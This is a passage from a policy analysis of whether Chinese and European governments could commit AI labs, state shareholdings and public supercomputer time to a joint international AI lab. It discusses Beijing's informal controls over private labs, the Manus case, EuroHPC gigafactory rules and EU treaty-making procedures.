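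Investors then valued Zhipu at just over 20 billion yuan, so 1 billion yuan bought a little under 5%. No city is likely to have bought much more than that in 2025, and the cities compete for the company's offices and taxes. Zhipu listed in Hong Kong on January 8, 2026. It sold 37.42 million new shares at HK$116.20 each, valuing the company at HK$51.8 billion, according to Caixin's *Zhipu AI Seeks Up to $640 Million in Hong Kong IPO* (2025). The sale gave new investors about 8% of the company and diluted existing shareholders.

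StepFun, in Shanghai, has a mix of investors similar to Zhipu's. It reportedly raised $717 million in January 2026 from investors that included companies and funds owned by Shanghai, two of its districts, and the cities of Wuxi and Xiamen. Tencent and private venture firms also took part.

The state is much less visible among the owners of MiniMax and Moonshot. MiniMax listed in Hong Kong a day after Zhipu. Alibaba was its largest outside shareholder before the listing, and its founder's shares carry ten votes each. Alibaba is also a major shareholder in Moonshot. It paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of the company in the year to March 2024, though later funding rounds have diluted that stake. Lazarus describes both Moonshot and StepFun as national champions funded by government entities and state-backed companies, but that description fits StepFun better.

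Alibaba and ByteDance, the largest companies that train frontier models in China, grew with foreign capital. Alibaba's shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and a partnership of senior managers nominates most of its directors, much as a trust elects most of Anthropic's. ByteDance has said that global investors own about 60% of it, its founder about 20% and its staff about 20%. Those investors include the American firms General Atlantic and Susquehanna. If ByteDance joined a US-China lab, the owners on the Chinese side would include American investors.

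Chinese AI companies now find it harder to raise foreign money. In late April 2026, China's planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American capital without its clearance, and American rules have restricted such investments since January 2025. Labs that need billions for chips will increasingly have to raise the money in China, where the state supplies or influences most venture capital.

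### What state investors change

PitchBook, a financial data company whose figures Lazarus reports, counted fewer than ten AI deals a year with government-linked investors in China before 2018, and more than 140 in 2025. The total value of Chinese AI deals, by contrast, has been $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, less than half of its 2021 peak. A count of deals does not measure how much of a company the state buys. DeepSeek's June round, with 2% state money, would count as one deal, and so would the round in which Shanghai's state investors invested 1 billion yuan in Zhipu.

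*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed study of what happens to companies after the state invests. The researchers assembled records on 1,863 government funds from 2000 to 2023. About 73% of the money went into other funds first, so they traced it through up to four layers of funds to the operating companies that received it. In total, government funds had invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI companies. The researchers compared these companies with others that had private backing or none.

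Private investors chose stronger companies than government funds did. When they invested, their companies had produced three times as much software as the government-backed ones. Afterwards, the government-backed companies increased their output faster, by about 500% by the end of 2023, but the privately backed ones still produced more in total. Fast growth is easier from a small base, and we cannot tell from this comparison what the same companies would have done without government money. Beraja and colleagues define AI companies broadly. They searched the registered business descriptions of Chinese companies for terms such as "big data" and "automation" and found 1.4 million matches, so very few of the companies in the study resemble a frontier lab.

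They also found that among companies that received both kinds of money, the government invested first in about 71% of cases. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested in the company directly than when the money had come through another fund. This suggests that private investors treat the government's choice of a company as a sign of official support. DeepSeek did not need that help, since private money dominated its first round and most of the state money came in the second.

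Luong and colleagues reviewed hundreds of Chinese documents from 2014 to 2020 and were more critical of the funds. They found officials with no investment experience in charge, neighbouring provinces backing the same industries, and venture funds that avoided young companies. They still judged guidance funds better than the subsidies these funds replaced. Both studies can be right, since a system can waste a lot of money while the AI companies it supports grow quickly.

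Neither study tests whether a state shareholder can make a company do something its founder opposes, which a pooling deal might require. Beraja and colleagues warn that officials' discretion over these funds could lead to corruption and political capture, but they measure software output rather than obedience to the state. The DeepSeek rounds are better evidence, because some of the most powerful state-owned companies in China wanted shares enough to accept them without votes.

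### Which part of the state owns the shares

Under *关于加强政府投资基金布局规划和投向指导的工作办法（试行）* (2026), a government investment fund is national if the State Council approved it and the central budget paid for it, and local if the money came from a local budget. Zhipu's city funds are therefore local, including the one that belongs to the city of Beijing. When people say that "Beijing" has invested in a lab, they may mean the city government, which has its own budget and wants to keep companies in the city.

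If the central government promised to put Zhipu into a joint lab in Singapore, the cities that invested in it would lose the jobs, tax revenue and local AI industry they had paid for. City-backed investors could ask for compensation or invoke any buy-back rights that survived the Hong Kong listing. The central leadership could probably overrule them, but it would do so through the Communist Party's power to decide who runs each city rather than through any shares of its own.

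The central government is more closely tied to the shares at DeepSeek, because it ultimately owns most of the state-owned companies in the second partnership. But even if it gave all of them the same instruction, they would have no votes to cast, because Liang decides how both partnerships vote. He and the companies connected to his hedge fund also own most of the remaining shares. If the central government can make DeepSeek join an international project, that power does not come from its shares.

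## How Beijing directs labs it does not own

Beijing can give DeepSeek orders without owning it. The Communist Party has members inside private companies, regulators decide which models may go on sale, and other agencies control foreign investment, chip purchases and travel. These powers work well for stopping a lab from doing something, but much less well for getting it to do good work, which a joint project would also need.

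### Party committees and special management shares

The Chinese Communist Party's constitution calls for a party organisation wherever three or more full members work, and large companies usually have a party committee. In a state-owned company, the committee discusses major decisions before the board takes them. In a private company, it passes on party policy and checks whether the company obeys the law, but has no formal power to dismiss the founder or approve a merger. Its members still owe the party obedience, and its secretary is often a senior manager, so Beijing can use the committee to learn what a lab is planning and to tell executives what it wants.

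If the executives resist, a regulator has to step in. ByteDance already had a party committee when regulators shut down its popular joke app in April 2018. The shutdown led the founder, Zhang Yiming, to apologise publicly the next day and promise to strengthen the party's work in the company and raise the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000.

A special management share, the Chinese version of a golden share, gives the state a board seat. In 2021 three state bodies, including a fund of the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), together took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary that holds licences for Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok) and the news app Toutiao. They appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. In January 2023 a fund of the same regulator reportedly took 1% of an Alibaba unit in Guangzhou to supervise content on Alibaba's video and browser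 services.

A director like this can read board papers, object to decisions and block some of them if the company's articles grant a veto. But both stakes are in subsidiaries that distribute content, not in the parent companies, so neither would let Beijing vote to put ByteDance's or Alibaba's model developers into a joint lab.

### Registration, chips and state customers

A company that offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public must first pass a security assessment and file its model with the Cyberspace Administration. By the end of 2025, more than 700 models had completed this filing, according to Lawfare. The regulator can use this requirement to shut a lab out of its home market, which would ruin most start-ups. But the 2023 rules exempt models not offered to the public, so a lab can train its best model and keep it in-house without filing. The regulator also cannot use the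 procedure to make a lab build a model or give one to a foreign partner.

Chips give Beijing a stronger hold over the labs. After Washington approved limited exports of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese labs from buying it, although it outperforms the domestic chips available to them. Lawfare attributes this to a wish to steer demand to Chinese chipmakers. The state is also building computing capacity that it can allocate as it likes. Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, writes in *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (The Cairo Review) that the state-assets regulator has pressed the companies it supervises to invest in data centres, and that the current five-year plan provides for government purchases and leasing of computing power.

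Beijing could offer this capacity to a lab that joined an international project and refuse it to one that stayed out. It could use contracts with ministries and state-owned companies in the same way, though these would matter less to DeepSeek, which hedge-fund profits funded for years, than to a lab that depends on public-sector customers.

But the state cannot hand out chips that Chinese factories cannot make, and labs may get poor results from the ones they can. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train its next model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek tried, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia chips for training, which delayed the model.

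### The Manus case

In 2026 Beijing made an American company give up an AI start-up it had already bought. The start-up makes Manus, an AI agent that plans and carries out tasks for its user. Manus runs on other developers' models, so its maker is not a frontier lab. Beijing would probably guard a frontier lab such as DeepSeek more closely.

Manus began in China. Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a Chinese lawyer's analysis, traces the early product to engineers at Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, founded in April 2022. The founder, Xiao Hong, still held 28% of that company in early 2025. A Singapore company with almost the same name appeared around 2023 and became the product's official developer. In spring 2025 the American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment, and a few months later Manus moved its headquarters and most of its Chinese staff to Singapore. By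 December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and annual recurring revenue above $100 million.

Meta bought Manus, formally a Singaporean company, on December 29, 2025. Neither side disclosed the price, which Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) put at about $2 billion. Ten days after the purchase, China's commerce ministry announced that it would check whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment.

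In March the authorities called Xiao and his chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to meetings in Beijing and then kept them from leaving the country, according to Quartz (2026), which cites Reuters. Chambers points out that the Wall Street Journal described this as guidance to stay rather than a formal exit ban. The commerce ministry said it was not aware of the matter. Manus's former employees kept working at Meta's Singapore office while the two founders stayed in China.

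On April 27, the office in China's planning agency that reviews foreign investment for security risks prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to unwind it. The order was 54 Chinese characters long, according to Bloomberg Law's *China’s Meta Backlash Renders Manus Model ‘Officially Dead’* (2026). It gave no reasons, and the Foreign Investment Law rules out any appeal.

China's Foreign Investment Law covers both direct and indirect foreign investment in the country. Under the security review rules, a foreign investor needs clearance before taking control of a Chinese business in key technologies or important information technology. If the review office finds that a completed deal threatens national security, it can order the parties to dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

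None of this explains why a Singapore company counts as a Chinese business. The order refers to the "Manus project", not to a company. Chambers infers that the office treated the research in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous project with Chinese origins. Kenneth Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, similarly writes in *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026) that Chinese regulators look at where the technology, people and data came from. Both lawyers are reconstructing the office's reasoning, which it never published. The day after the order, Trivium China's *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026) noted that nobody yet knew how Beijing claimed jurisdiction or what it could do if Meta refused.

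Meta began to comply. By June it had cut Manus off from its internal data and told its staff to stop using the product. Manus's founders were trying to raise $1 billion towards buying the company back (Stan, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*, 2026). Singapore did not defend the sale. Its national development minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that Singapore does not decide whether a technology company may leave its home country (Caixin, *新加坡谈Manus*, 2026).

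In August, three earlier shareholders, Tencent, ZhenFund and HongShan, bought Manus back for $2 billion, according to a person close to the company cited in Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Manus warned users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the day of the sale. On September 1 it became independent again under its founders.

Beijing achieved this without owning shares in Manus, and private investors paid for the buyback. It probably helped that the founders were in China and that Meta sells billions of dollars of advertising a year to Chinese companies. But the order could not fully undo the deal, because Meta's engineers had worked alongside the Manus team for months and would remember what they had learned.

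The same office could review a joint lab. Zhou explains that "control" in the review rules includes any ability to materially influence a company's decisions, staff, finances or technology, even with less than half the shares. An American partner with an equal role in a merged lab would have that ability. The office can also approve deals with conditions, so Beijing could impose terms on the merger that the American partner had not negotiated.

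### Foreign money and travel

Chinese labs also need clearance to take American money, as the planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance in April. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that Moonshot and other start-ups then considered moving their legal home from overseas to mainland China. They had seen what happened to Manus, and regulators had signalled that companies incorporated offshore would find it harder to get approval to list on a stock market.

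Beijing can use these approvals to decide who may invest in a lab, but it still has to find someone else to supply the money. DeepSeek had plenty of willing Chinese investors. A weaker lab might not, and would then have to buy fewer chips or ask the state for help.

The controls on people are less formal. On May 26, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was restricting foreign travel by founders, researchers and executives at private AI companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Top researchers were handing their passports to their employers, on the grounds that their work might expose them to state or commercial secrets. The Next Web notes that employers sometimes present the practice as company policy and sometimes as government guidance. The first known case was at DeepSeek, soon after it released its R1 model. The Next Web doubts that the authorities can enforce the practice on several thousand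 researchers as easily as on a handful at DeepSeek.

Beijing then issued written rules. Since July 1, China's outbound investment regulations have restricted companies from sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training abroad in connection with prohibited exports, as the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy* explains. Since September 15, central government departments have been able to bar citizens from leaving if they break export-control or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security. The text, translated by Sinocism, sets no maximum length for such a ban, but it sets a three-year limit for citizens who endanger national security while abroad.

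The law firm Han Kun (2026) stresses that under the September rule, the authorities must identify a violation and give written notice, and may not bar people from leaving solely because of their job or employer. Taking passports from researchers because they work on frontier models does almost exactly that, so the informal practice goes further than the published law allows.

If a joint lab opened in Singapore, its Chinese engineers would need Beijing's permission to work there, and Beijing could later call them home or stop them from going back after a holiday in China. Washington can restrict what American researchers share with foreigners, but it has no comparable system for keeping them in the country. In a dispute, China could withdraw its half of the staff much more easily than the United States could.

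Beijing can also use the same powers to let people and technology leave. After the Manus order, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, insisted that China was not forbidding AI companies to go abroad (*The prohibition of the Manus acquisition*). If the leadership wanted a lab to join an international project, the lab could presumably get every approval it needed.

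### Keeping a lab productive

Official approval would allow Chinese researchers to work at the joint lab. They would then have to share their best ideas with recent rivals, and an official cannot easily tell whether a researcher is holding something back. A researcher without a passport can still resign, join another Chinese company or work less hard.

Triolo describes a "paradox of control" in which Beijing can compel cooperation more easily than Washington can, but a lab also needs elite engineers, commercial customers and room to experiment. If the state took over a lab and its best researchers left, the lab could fall behind even with privileged access to state computing power. Beijing has not taken over a leading AI lab, so this is a prediction, but it fits the official policies Triolo cites, which promise better pay, easier movement between companies and research institutes, and support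 for private firms. These promises suggest that officials do not think orders are enough.

The risk would be greatest with a lab like DeepSeek, where Liang Wenfeng supplies much of the direction as well as the money. Beijing might be able to make him sign a merger agreement, but it would have more trouble making him run the merged lab with the same energy after he had lost control of his own.

### Steering or state assets in all but name

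Triolo argues that Beijing will steer its labs before it considers seizing them, because it already has so many ways to influence them. He lists five conditions that could lead to harsher measures:

- A lab becomes indispensable and resists state guidance, especially on military or security matters.
- An AI model causes a serious safety or political incident.
- China faces a war or an acute crisis, for example over Taiwan.
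- American or allied labs cross a dangerous threshold while China still depends on private companies whose incentives differ from the state's.
- The labs use foreign data centres, cloud services or capital in ways that Beijing cannot accept.

Even then, he expects tighter licensing, compulsory government access and direct instructions before any formal takeover.

In The Wire China in 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reported no sign of a large state project to build artificial general intelligence. They also pointed to a law passed that April that promises private companies stronger protection. Both points support Triolo's account. DeepSeek's funding rounds also fit it, since powerful state-owned companies accepted non-voting shares on terms Liang set.

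Many American analysts, as Triolo acknowledges, think China has already nationalised its labs in all but name. A US House committee took a similar position in April 2025, when it called DeepSeek the Chinese Communist Party's "latest tool" in the title of a report. Supporters of this view can cite the passport controls, the Manus order and the 2017 National Intelligence Law, which requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work.

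The case of Ant Group, the payments company Jack Ma founded, is stronger evidence. The state had no controlling stake in Ant, but regulators halted its record stock market listing in November 2020, two days before trading was due to start, and then made it restructure. The pressure ended with Ma losing control of the company. In January 2023 Ant announced that his share of the votes would fall from more than 50% to about 6%.

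The two sides also disagree about military work. Triolo sees no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved with the armed forces, and notes that Anthropic has engineers inside the US National Security Agency. But a senior American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations. The official released little of the evidence, so outsiders cannot judge how extensive any such support is.

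Most of this evidence fits both views. Liang may have kept control of DeepSeek because Beijing needs him, or because Beijing has not yet asked him for anything he would refuse. A founder who remembers what happened to Ant is unlikely to defy an order in public, so we can infer little from the absence of open refusals. The two views differ on how Beijing would negotiate over a joint lab. If Triolo is right, Beijing would bargain with Liang before offering DeepSeek to the Americans, because it would want him to stay and do good work. If the labs are effectively state assets, Beijing could tell him after making the offer.

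## What Europe could bring to a pool

European governments own no frontier lab, but they have public money and supercomputers, which they could commit to a joint project without asking shareholders. Europe's best-known AI developer, the French company Mistral, belongs to its founders and outside investors. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Alphabet.

| Asset | Owner | What a European government could promise |
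|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC supercomputers | An EU body and the host countries | Computing time |
| AI gigafactories (planned) | Mostly private consortia | The public share of the computing time |
| EFAI (due to start in 2027) | A non-profit | Its research, if its founding rules allow |
| Bull, a supercomputer maker | The French state | New machines, built with imported chips |
| Mistral | Founders and investors, including a French state bank | Little without the owners' consent |
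| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Little without Alphabet's consent |

### The EuroHPC supercomputers

The EU and its member countries buy supercomputers together through the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking, or EuroHPC. A Joint Undertaking is a legal body that the EU sets up to run a research programme with public and private members. For its largest machines, EuroHPC pays up to half the purchase price and the host country pays the rest. EuroHPC owns the machine, a national research centre runs it, and EuroHPC and the host country divide the computing time in proportion to what they paid.

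JUPITER, in Jülich, Germany, opened in September 2025 with about 24,000 Nvidia chips. It cost about €500 million, half from EuroHPC and half from German federal and state governments. LUMI-AI, a €388 million machine for Finland, is on order. EuroHPC and six countries are paying for it, and Bull will build it with American AMD chips, according to Stanciuc's *Europe has ordered a €388M AI supercomputer from its own state-owned champion* (2026).

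Governments could give a joint lab time on these machines, but would have to take it from current users, mainly publicly funded researchers, public bodies and small companies. The machines are also too small for frontier work. In the preamble to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), ministers expected Europe's most advanced public sites to develop "mainly middle-range AI models". They thought the next frontier models would need at least three to four times as many chips as the largest of those sites had.

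### How a gigafactory would work

The regulation lets EuroHPC help pay for AI gigafactories, data centres big enough to train and run very large models. The plan is for each to have at least 100,000 advanced chips.

Private companies would pay for most of a gigafactory. The EU covers up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, and one or more participating countries must at least match the EU's payment. A consortium pays the rest, plus all the running costs. The EU and the countries receive computing time in proportion to their money. If the equipment for 100,000 chips cost €4 billion and the EU paid its full 17%, the shares could look like this:

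| Payer | Payment | Share of computing time | Equivalent in chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | €680 million | 17% | 17,000 |
| Participating countries | €680 million | 17% | 17,000 |
| Consortium | €2.64 billion | 66% | 66,000 |

For at least five years, EuroHPC owns the equipment bought with EU money. If the consortium then takes it over, the EU receives the equipment's remaining value as computing time. The EU can instead pay in advance for guaranteed computing time without owning any equipment.

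A gigafactory must be in an EU country. The organisation that represents the consortium must have its headquarters in the EU, and people or companies established there must control it. The rules for other members are looser. Each call for bids must restrict membership, and EuroHPC can exclude outsiders whose participation would harm the EU's security or autonomy. But companies from a country that signs a cooperation agreement with the EU are exempt in principle, and a call may admit others that meet its security conditions.

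The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) records that Parliament voted 604 to 37 in December 2025 for a stricter rule, which would have kept outside entities out unless the Commission cleared them case by case. Parliament had only an advisory role, and the Council adopted the softer version. An American company could therefore probably join a consortium if the United States signed an agreement, but a Chinese company would find it much harder to show that it posed no security risk.

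Separate rules limit who can use the machines. The EU must give its share of the computing time to users based in an EU country or in a country associated with certain EU programmes. A joint lab with its legal seat in Luxembourg might qualify, while one in Singapore would not. The consortium can sell its own share more freely, but if a sale to a foreign lab might raise security concerns, a body of Commission and national officials must approve it first. The same body must approve any change in the site's ultimate ownership and any move of critical equipment out of the EU.

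### The money so far

The Commission opened bidding for up to seven gigafactories on July 30, 2026. It offered €10 billion in public money and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors, according to McNeil's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026). This split fits the funding rule of 17% from the EU and 17% from member countries, which together make up about a third of the €30 billion total. If that rule applies, only about half of the €10 billion would come from the EU's own budget.

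Only about €1 billion of the money is committed, according to *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026). If all of that is EU money, it would support about €5.9 billion of equipment at the full 17% rate, enough for one site of average size and part of a second.

The companies competing for the sites include Deutsche Telekom and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, according to the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Digitale Souveränität*. The German government and its development bank own more than a quarter of Deutsche Telekom, so some of the "private" money could come from a partly state-owned company.

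If companies build all seven sites, they will more than double the computing power of the 19 AI data centres now in the EU's network. The EU and its member countries, with 17% each, would then control computing time equal to about 238,000 chips. That is a large public resource, but xAI already had about 200,000 chips at its Memphis site in 2025. The European sites would also be expensive to run, because electricity in the EU can cost two or three times as much as in the United States or China, according to McNeil. As Stan points out, the chips would still be American, so Europe's main contribution to a pool would depend on supplies from one of its partners.

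### A public lab and a competition

EFAI, Europe's new public-private lab, is meant to supply some of the research that the supercomputers cannot. The Élysée calls it the European Future AI Initiative, while Telecompaper calls it the European Future AI Lab. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland started it with the European Commission.

The private partners' €800 million comes to €160 million a year over five years, while the governments mainly contribute computing time. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French press article, puts that computing time at 100 million GPU-hours a year. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour, so this equals about 11,400 chips running around the clock.

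That is enough for serious research. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, so EFAI could do about 36 runs of that size a year. But V3 is now an old model, and DeepSeek's figure left out the experiments before the final run. EFAI's aim is also different, since it plans open research into new kinds of AI, such as models of the physical world. An open lab would have fewer secrets to bring to a pool.

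EFAI probably grew out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, which France, Germany and the Commission had planned to launch in early 2026. *Frontier AI initiative*, an analysis of that plan by the think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), cites an estimate that only organisations with billion-dollar budgets will be able to train frontier models from 2027. EFAI's annual private funding is less than a fifth of that. Under the earlier plan, the lab would hand its most successful projects to companies once "private capital can take over". If EFAI does the same, governments could lose control of its best work just as foreign partners became interested in it.

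As a non-profit, EFAI has no shareholders to buy out, which should make it easier to pool than Mistral or Anthropic. But a non-profit can be a foundation, an association or a Joint Undertaking, and each gives governments different powers. EFAI's founding documents will determine whether the seven countries can direct its research or must persuade the private partners first. EFAI's advisory committee already includes Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026).

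The Commission is also looking for an existing team that could train a frontier model. In February 2026 it opened the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition that will fund a single project (European Commission, *Turning strategy into action*, 2026). EuroHPC JU (2026) describes it as the second competition of its kind. The four winners of the first, in 2024, shared €1 million and 8 million hours of supercomputer time.

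Under the 2026 regulation, the EU may also give free computing time to the winners of EU-wide competitions to build open frontier models. The winners must make their models widely available to European authorities, researchers and businesses. If they do this by publishing the weights, American and Chinese labs can download the models too, whether or not they join a pool with Europe.

### The companies Europe hosts

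Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in Paris in 2023. ASML, a Dutch company that makes equipment for chip factories, became its largest shareholder in September 2025. It invested €1.3 billion in a €1.7 billion funding round for about 11% of Mistral and a seat on its strategic committee. The round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion. Nvidia, several American venture firms and Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank, also took part. Any later round would have diluted these stakes.

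Mistral relied on American money before ASML invested. CEPS's *Towards a European Large Scale Initiative on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) noted that North American companies made up much of Mistral's €600 million round that year, alongside French banks. CEPS saw this as a reason to doubt that market forces alone would produce a fully European model. To offer Mistral to a joint lab, France would have to satisfy the company's American investors as well as its founders and ASML.

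Bpifrance is a minority investor, so its shares would not let the French government make Mistral join a pool. France can block foreign takeovers of AI companies on security grounds, but it could not use that power to make Mistral join either.

Governments can still persuade companies to work together. On the day EFAI launched, the French president and the Dutch prime minister brought together eight European companies, including Airbus, Siemens, ASML and Mistral. ASML and Mistral agreed to work on European computing capacity for advanced models, according to Econostrum's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Mistral already runs one of the EU's largest AI data centres. But as McNeil observes, it has not kept pace with OpenAI or DeepSeek, so even if Mistral were willing to join a pool, Europe would not have a frontier lab to contribute.

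Google DeepMind is at the frontier, but Alphabet owns it, so the British government could not offer it to anyone. The government could make a transfer difficult, because it can review a sale on national security grounds and many of the researchers live in Britain. Britain is also outside the EU, so an EU promise would not bind it. The British government could itself contribute time on public machines such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has about 5,400 Nvidia chips.

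ASML may be more useful to Europe in negotiations than any European AI developer. It is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines needed to produce the most advanced chips. The Dutch government decides whether ASML may export them, and could offer export licences in return for better terms. But those machines go to chip factories, and a joint lab would still need researchers from somewhere else.

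### Computing time without a lab

European governments and EU bodies could commit computing time and public money by a vote, within the limits of their budgets and the access rules. They would not need a founder's agreement, and no shareholder could demand a better price. They could also start with perhaps 5% of their computing hours and add more if the project went well, whereas contributing 5% of a company like OpenAI would be much harder.

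But besides chips, training a model takes people who can design it, choose the data and find out why a training run has failed. Most of the people who have done this at the frontier work for American and Chinese companies, so other countries would have to staff the lab that Europe was supporting.

Europe's computing time would be most valuable to a partner with excellent researchers and too few chips, which describes DeepSeek better than OpenAI. But DeepSeek would have the most trouble getting access, because of the EU's security conditions and American limits on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips.

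## Who would sign for Europe

European governments could vote to commit computing time to a joint lab, but it is less clear which body should hold that vote. The European Union can sign treaties in its own name, but only on subjects where its 27 member countries have given it power. A deal to pool AI labs might cover research money, computing time, market rules, export licences, military secrets and the ownership of a company. The Union has power over some of these and national governments over others, so no single signatory could commit Europe to all of them.

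### What the Union may promise

The Union has exclusive power over a few subjects, including trade, which means that only it may act on them. It shares power with member states over most other subjects, such as energy and the single market, where the states may generally make their own laws until the Union does. On industrial policy and education, the Union may only support what the states do.

The EU shares power over research with its member states, but unusually, an EU programme never stops a member state from running its own. The EU could commit its supercomputer time to a joint lab with the Americans while France funded a different one.

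The Union can also gain exclusive power over a treaty by legislating first, because only the Union may sign an international agreement that might affect common EU rules. For example, the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The Union signed for all its members because the treaty overlapped with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. But countries that join the treaty need not apply it to their national security work, and a joint frontier lab could hardly avoid such work.

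National security is the "sole responsibility" of each member state under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union. The Union therefore could not promise that French intelligence would help guard the joint lab's weights, or that Germany would give a Chinese engineer security clearance.

Member states also keep control of the rules on who may own property, under Article 345 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). France could buy Mistral and put it into a joint lab, but the EU could not make it. France would still have to respect the rest of EU law. In 2002 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a golden share that let the French government control large shareholdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, because it restricted the free movement of capital.

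| Promise | Who could make it |
|---|---|
| EU research money and the EU's share of supercomputer time | The Union |
| A country's own share of supercomputer time | That country |
| An exemption from the AI Act or EU merger rules | The Union |
| Export licences for chipmaking machines | The national government, under EU trade law |
| Security clearances and help from intelligence services | The national government |
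| The purchase or nationalisation of a lab | The national government |

### How the Union makes a treaty

Article 218 TFEU sets out how the EU makes international agreements. The European Commission, the EU's executive, normally recommends opening talks. The Council, where ministers from the member states vote, authorises them and can give the negotiator instructions. The Council then decides whether to sign the negotiated text and later whether to conclude it, which makes it binding. The European Parliament must consent first if the agreement sets up institutions of its own or has important consequences for the EU budget, and an agreement to create a joint lab would probably do both. Any member state can ask the Court of Justice whether the agreement is compatible with the EU treaties.

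The Council usually decides by qualified majority, which takes at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. But foreign and security policy generally requires unanimity, and the Court looks at an agreement's main purpose to decide which rule applies. A qualified majority could approve joining a lab meant to speed up medical research. But Goldstein and Salib propose a lab meant to prevent a war between the great powers. If Europe joined it for that reason, the Council might have to treat the deal as security policy, and any government could veto it.

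The Union could sign such a deal alone, but there are three other ways for Europe to take part.

| Route | Who must agree | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| The Union alone | The Council, usually by qualified majority, and normally Parliament | It cannot promise a lab or help with security |
| A mixed agreement | The Union and all 27 member states | One parliament can hold up the whole deal |
| A Joint Undertaking | The Council by qualified majority, after asking Parliament's opinion | It can run research but cannot bind Europe to a wider deal |
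| A treaty among willing states | Each state that joins | It cannot promise what belongs to the Union |

### Mixed agreements and the Canadian trade deal

When a deal contains promises that only the member states can make, the Union and its members usually sign it together. Each of the 27 members must then ratify this "mixed agreement" under its own constitution. Every additional ratification shrinks Europe's win-set, the range of deals that could gain consent at home.

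CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, shows that a single region can hold up an EU agreement. The Commission thought the Union could conclude it alone, but national governments wanted a say, so in July 2016 the Commission proposed it as a mixed agreement, which member states must also sign. In Belgium, regional parliaments must approve treaties that touch their powers. On October 14, 2016, the parliament of Wallonia, a region of 3.6 million people, refused to let the Belgian government sign. Its main objections concerned farming and a new court in which foreign investors could sue governments.

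Canada's prime minister had planned to fly to Brussels for the signing on October 27 but had to put off the trip. The Belgians reached a compromise that day, and the two sides signed on October 30. The wording of the treaty did not change. Wallonia got declarations about how to interpret it and a promise that Belgium would ask the Court of Justice to review the investor court. The Court approved the investor court in 2019.

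Wallonia delayed the signing of CETA by only three days, but in 2025, nine years later, ten member states had still not ratified it. Most of the agreement has nevertheless applied since September 2017, because the Union can provisionally apply the parts within its own powers, but the investor court is not yet in force.

A pooling agreement could split in the same way. The Union's computing time might be available within a year, while the clauses on security and the transfer of labs would still need 27 ratifications. That would suit a partner that mainly wanted computing time, but one that had agreed to hand over its best lab would be less willing to start before those clauses were ratified.

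The Union has since separated the two halves from the start. In 2018 it alone signed a trade agreement with Singapore, and it put investment protection into a second, mixed agreement. The trade agreement took effect in November 2019, while the investment agreement still lacked some ratifications in 2025.

### A Joint Undertaking

Article 187 TFEU also lets the Union create its own body to do the work, a Joint Undertaking such as EuroHPC. The Council decides, the European Parliament gives only an opinion, and no national parliament has to ratify the decision.

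The procedure can be fast. The Commission proposed the rules for AI gigafactories on July 15, 2025, and every national delegation had voted for them by January 16, 2026, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026).

CFG's *Building CERN for AI* recommends this route for a large European public lab. The Good Lobby, a non-profit, compared the legal forms of six existing institutions for CFG and found that a Joint Undertaking fitted best. A Joint Undertaking can accept private money, develop commercial products, set its own salaries and admit countries outside the EU. CFG also praises how quickly EuroHPC was set up, describing it as operational ten months after the Commission proposed it. That description is generous, because EuroHPC existed in law by then but did not manage its own budget until September 2020. CFG also quotes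 EU auditors on EuroHPC's trouble hiring, which left it with 36 staff in 2023.

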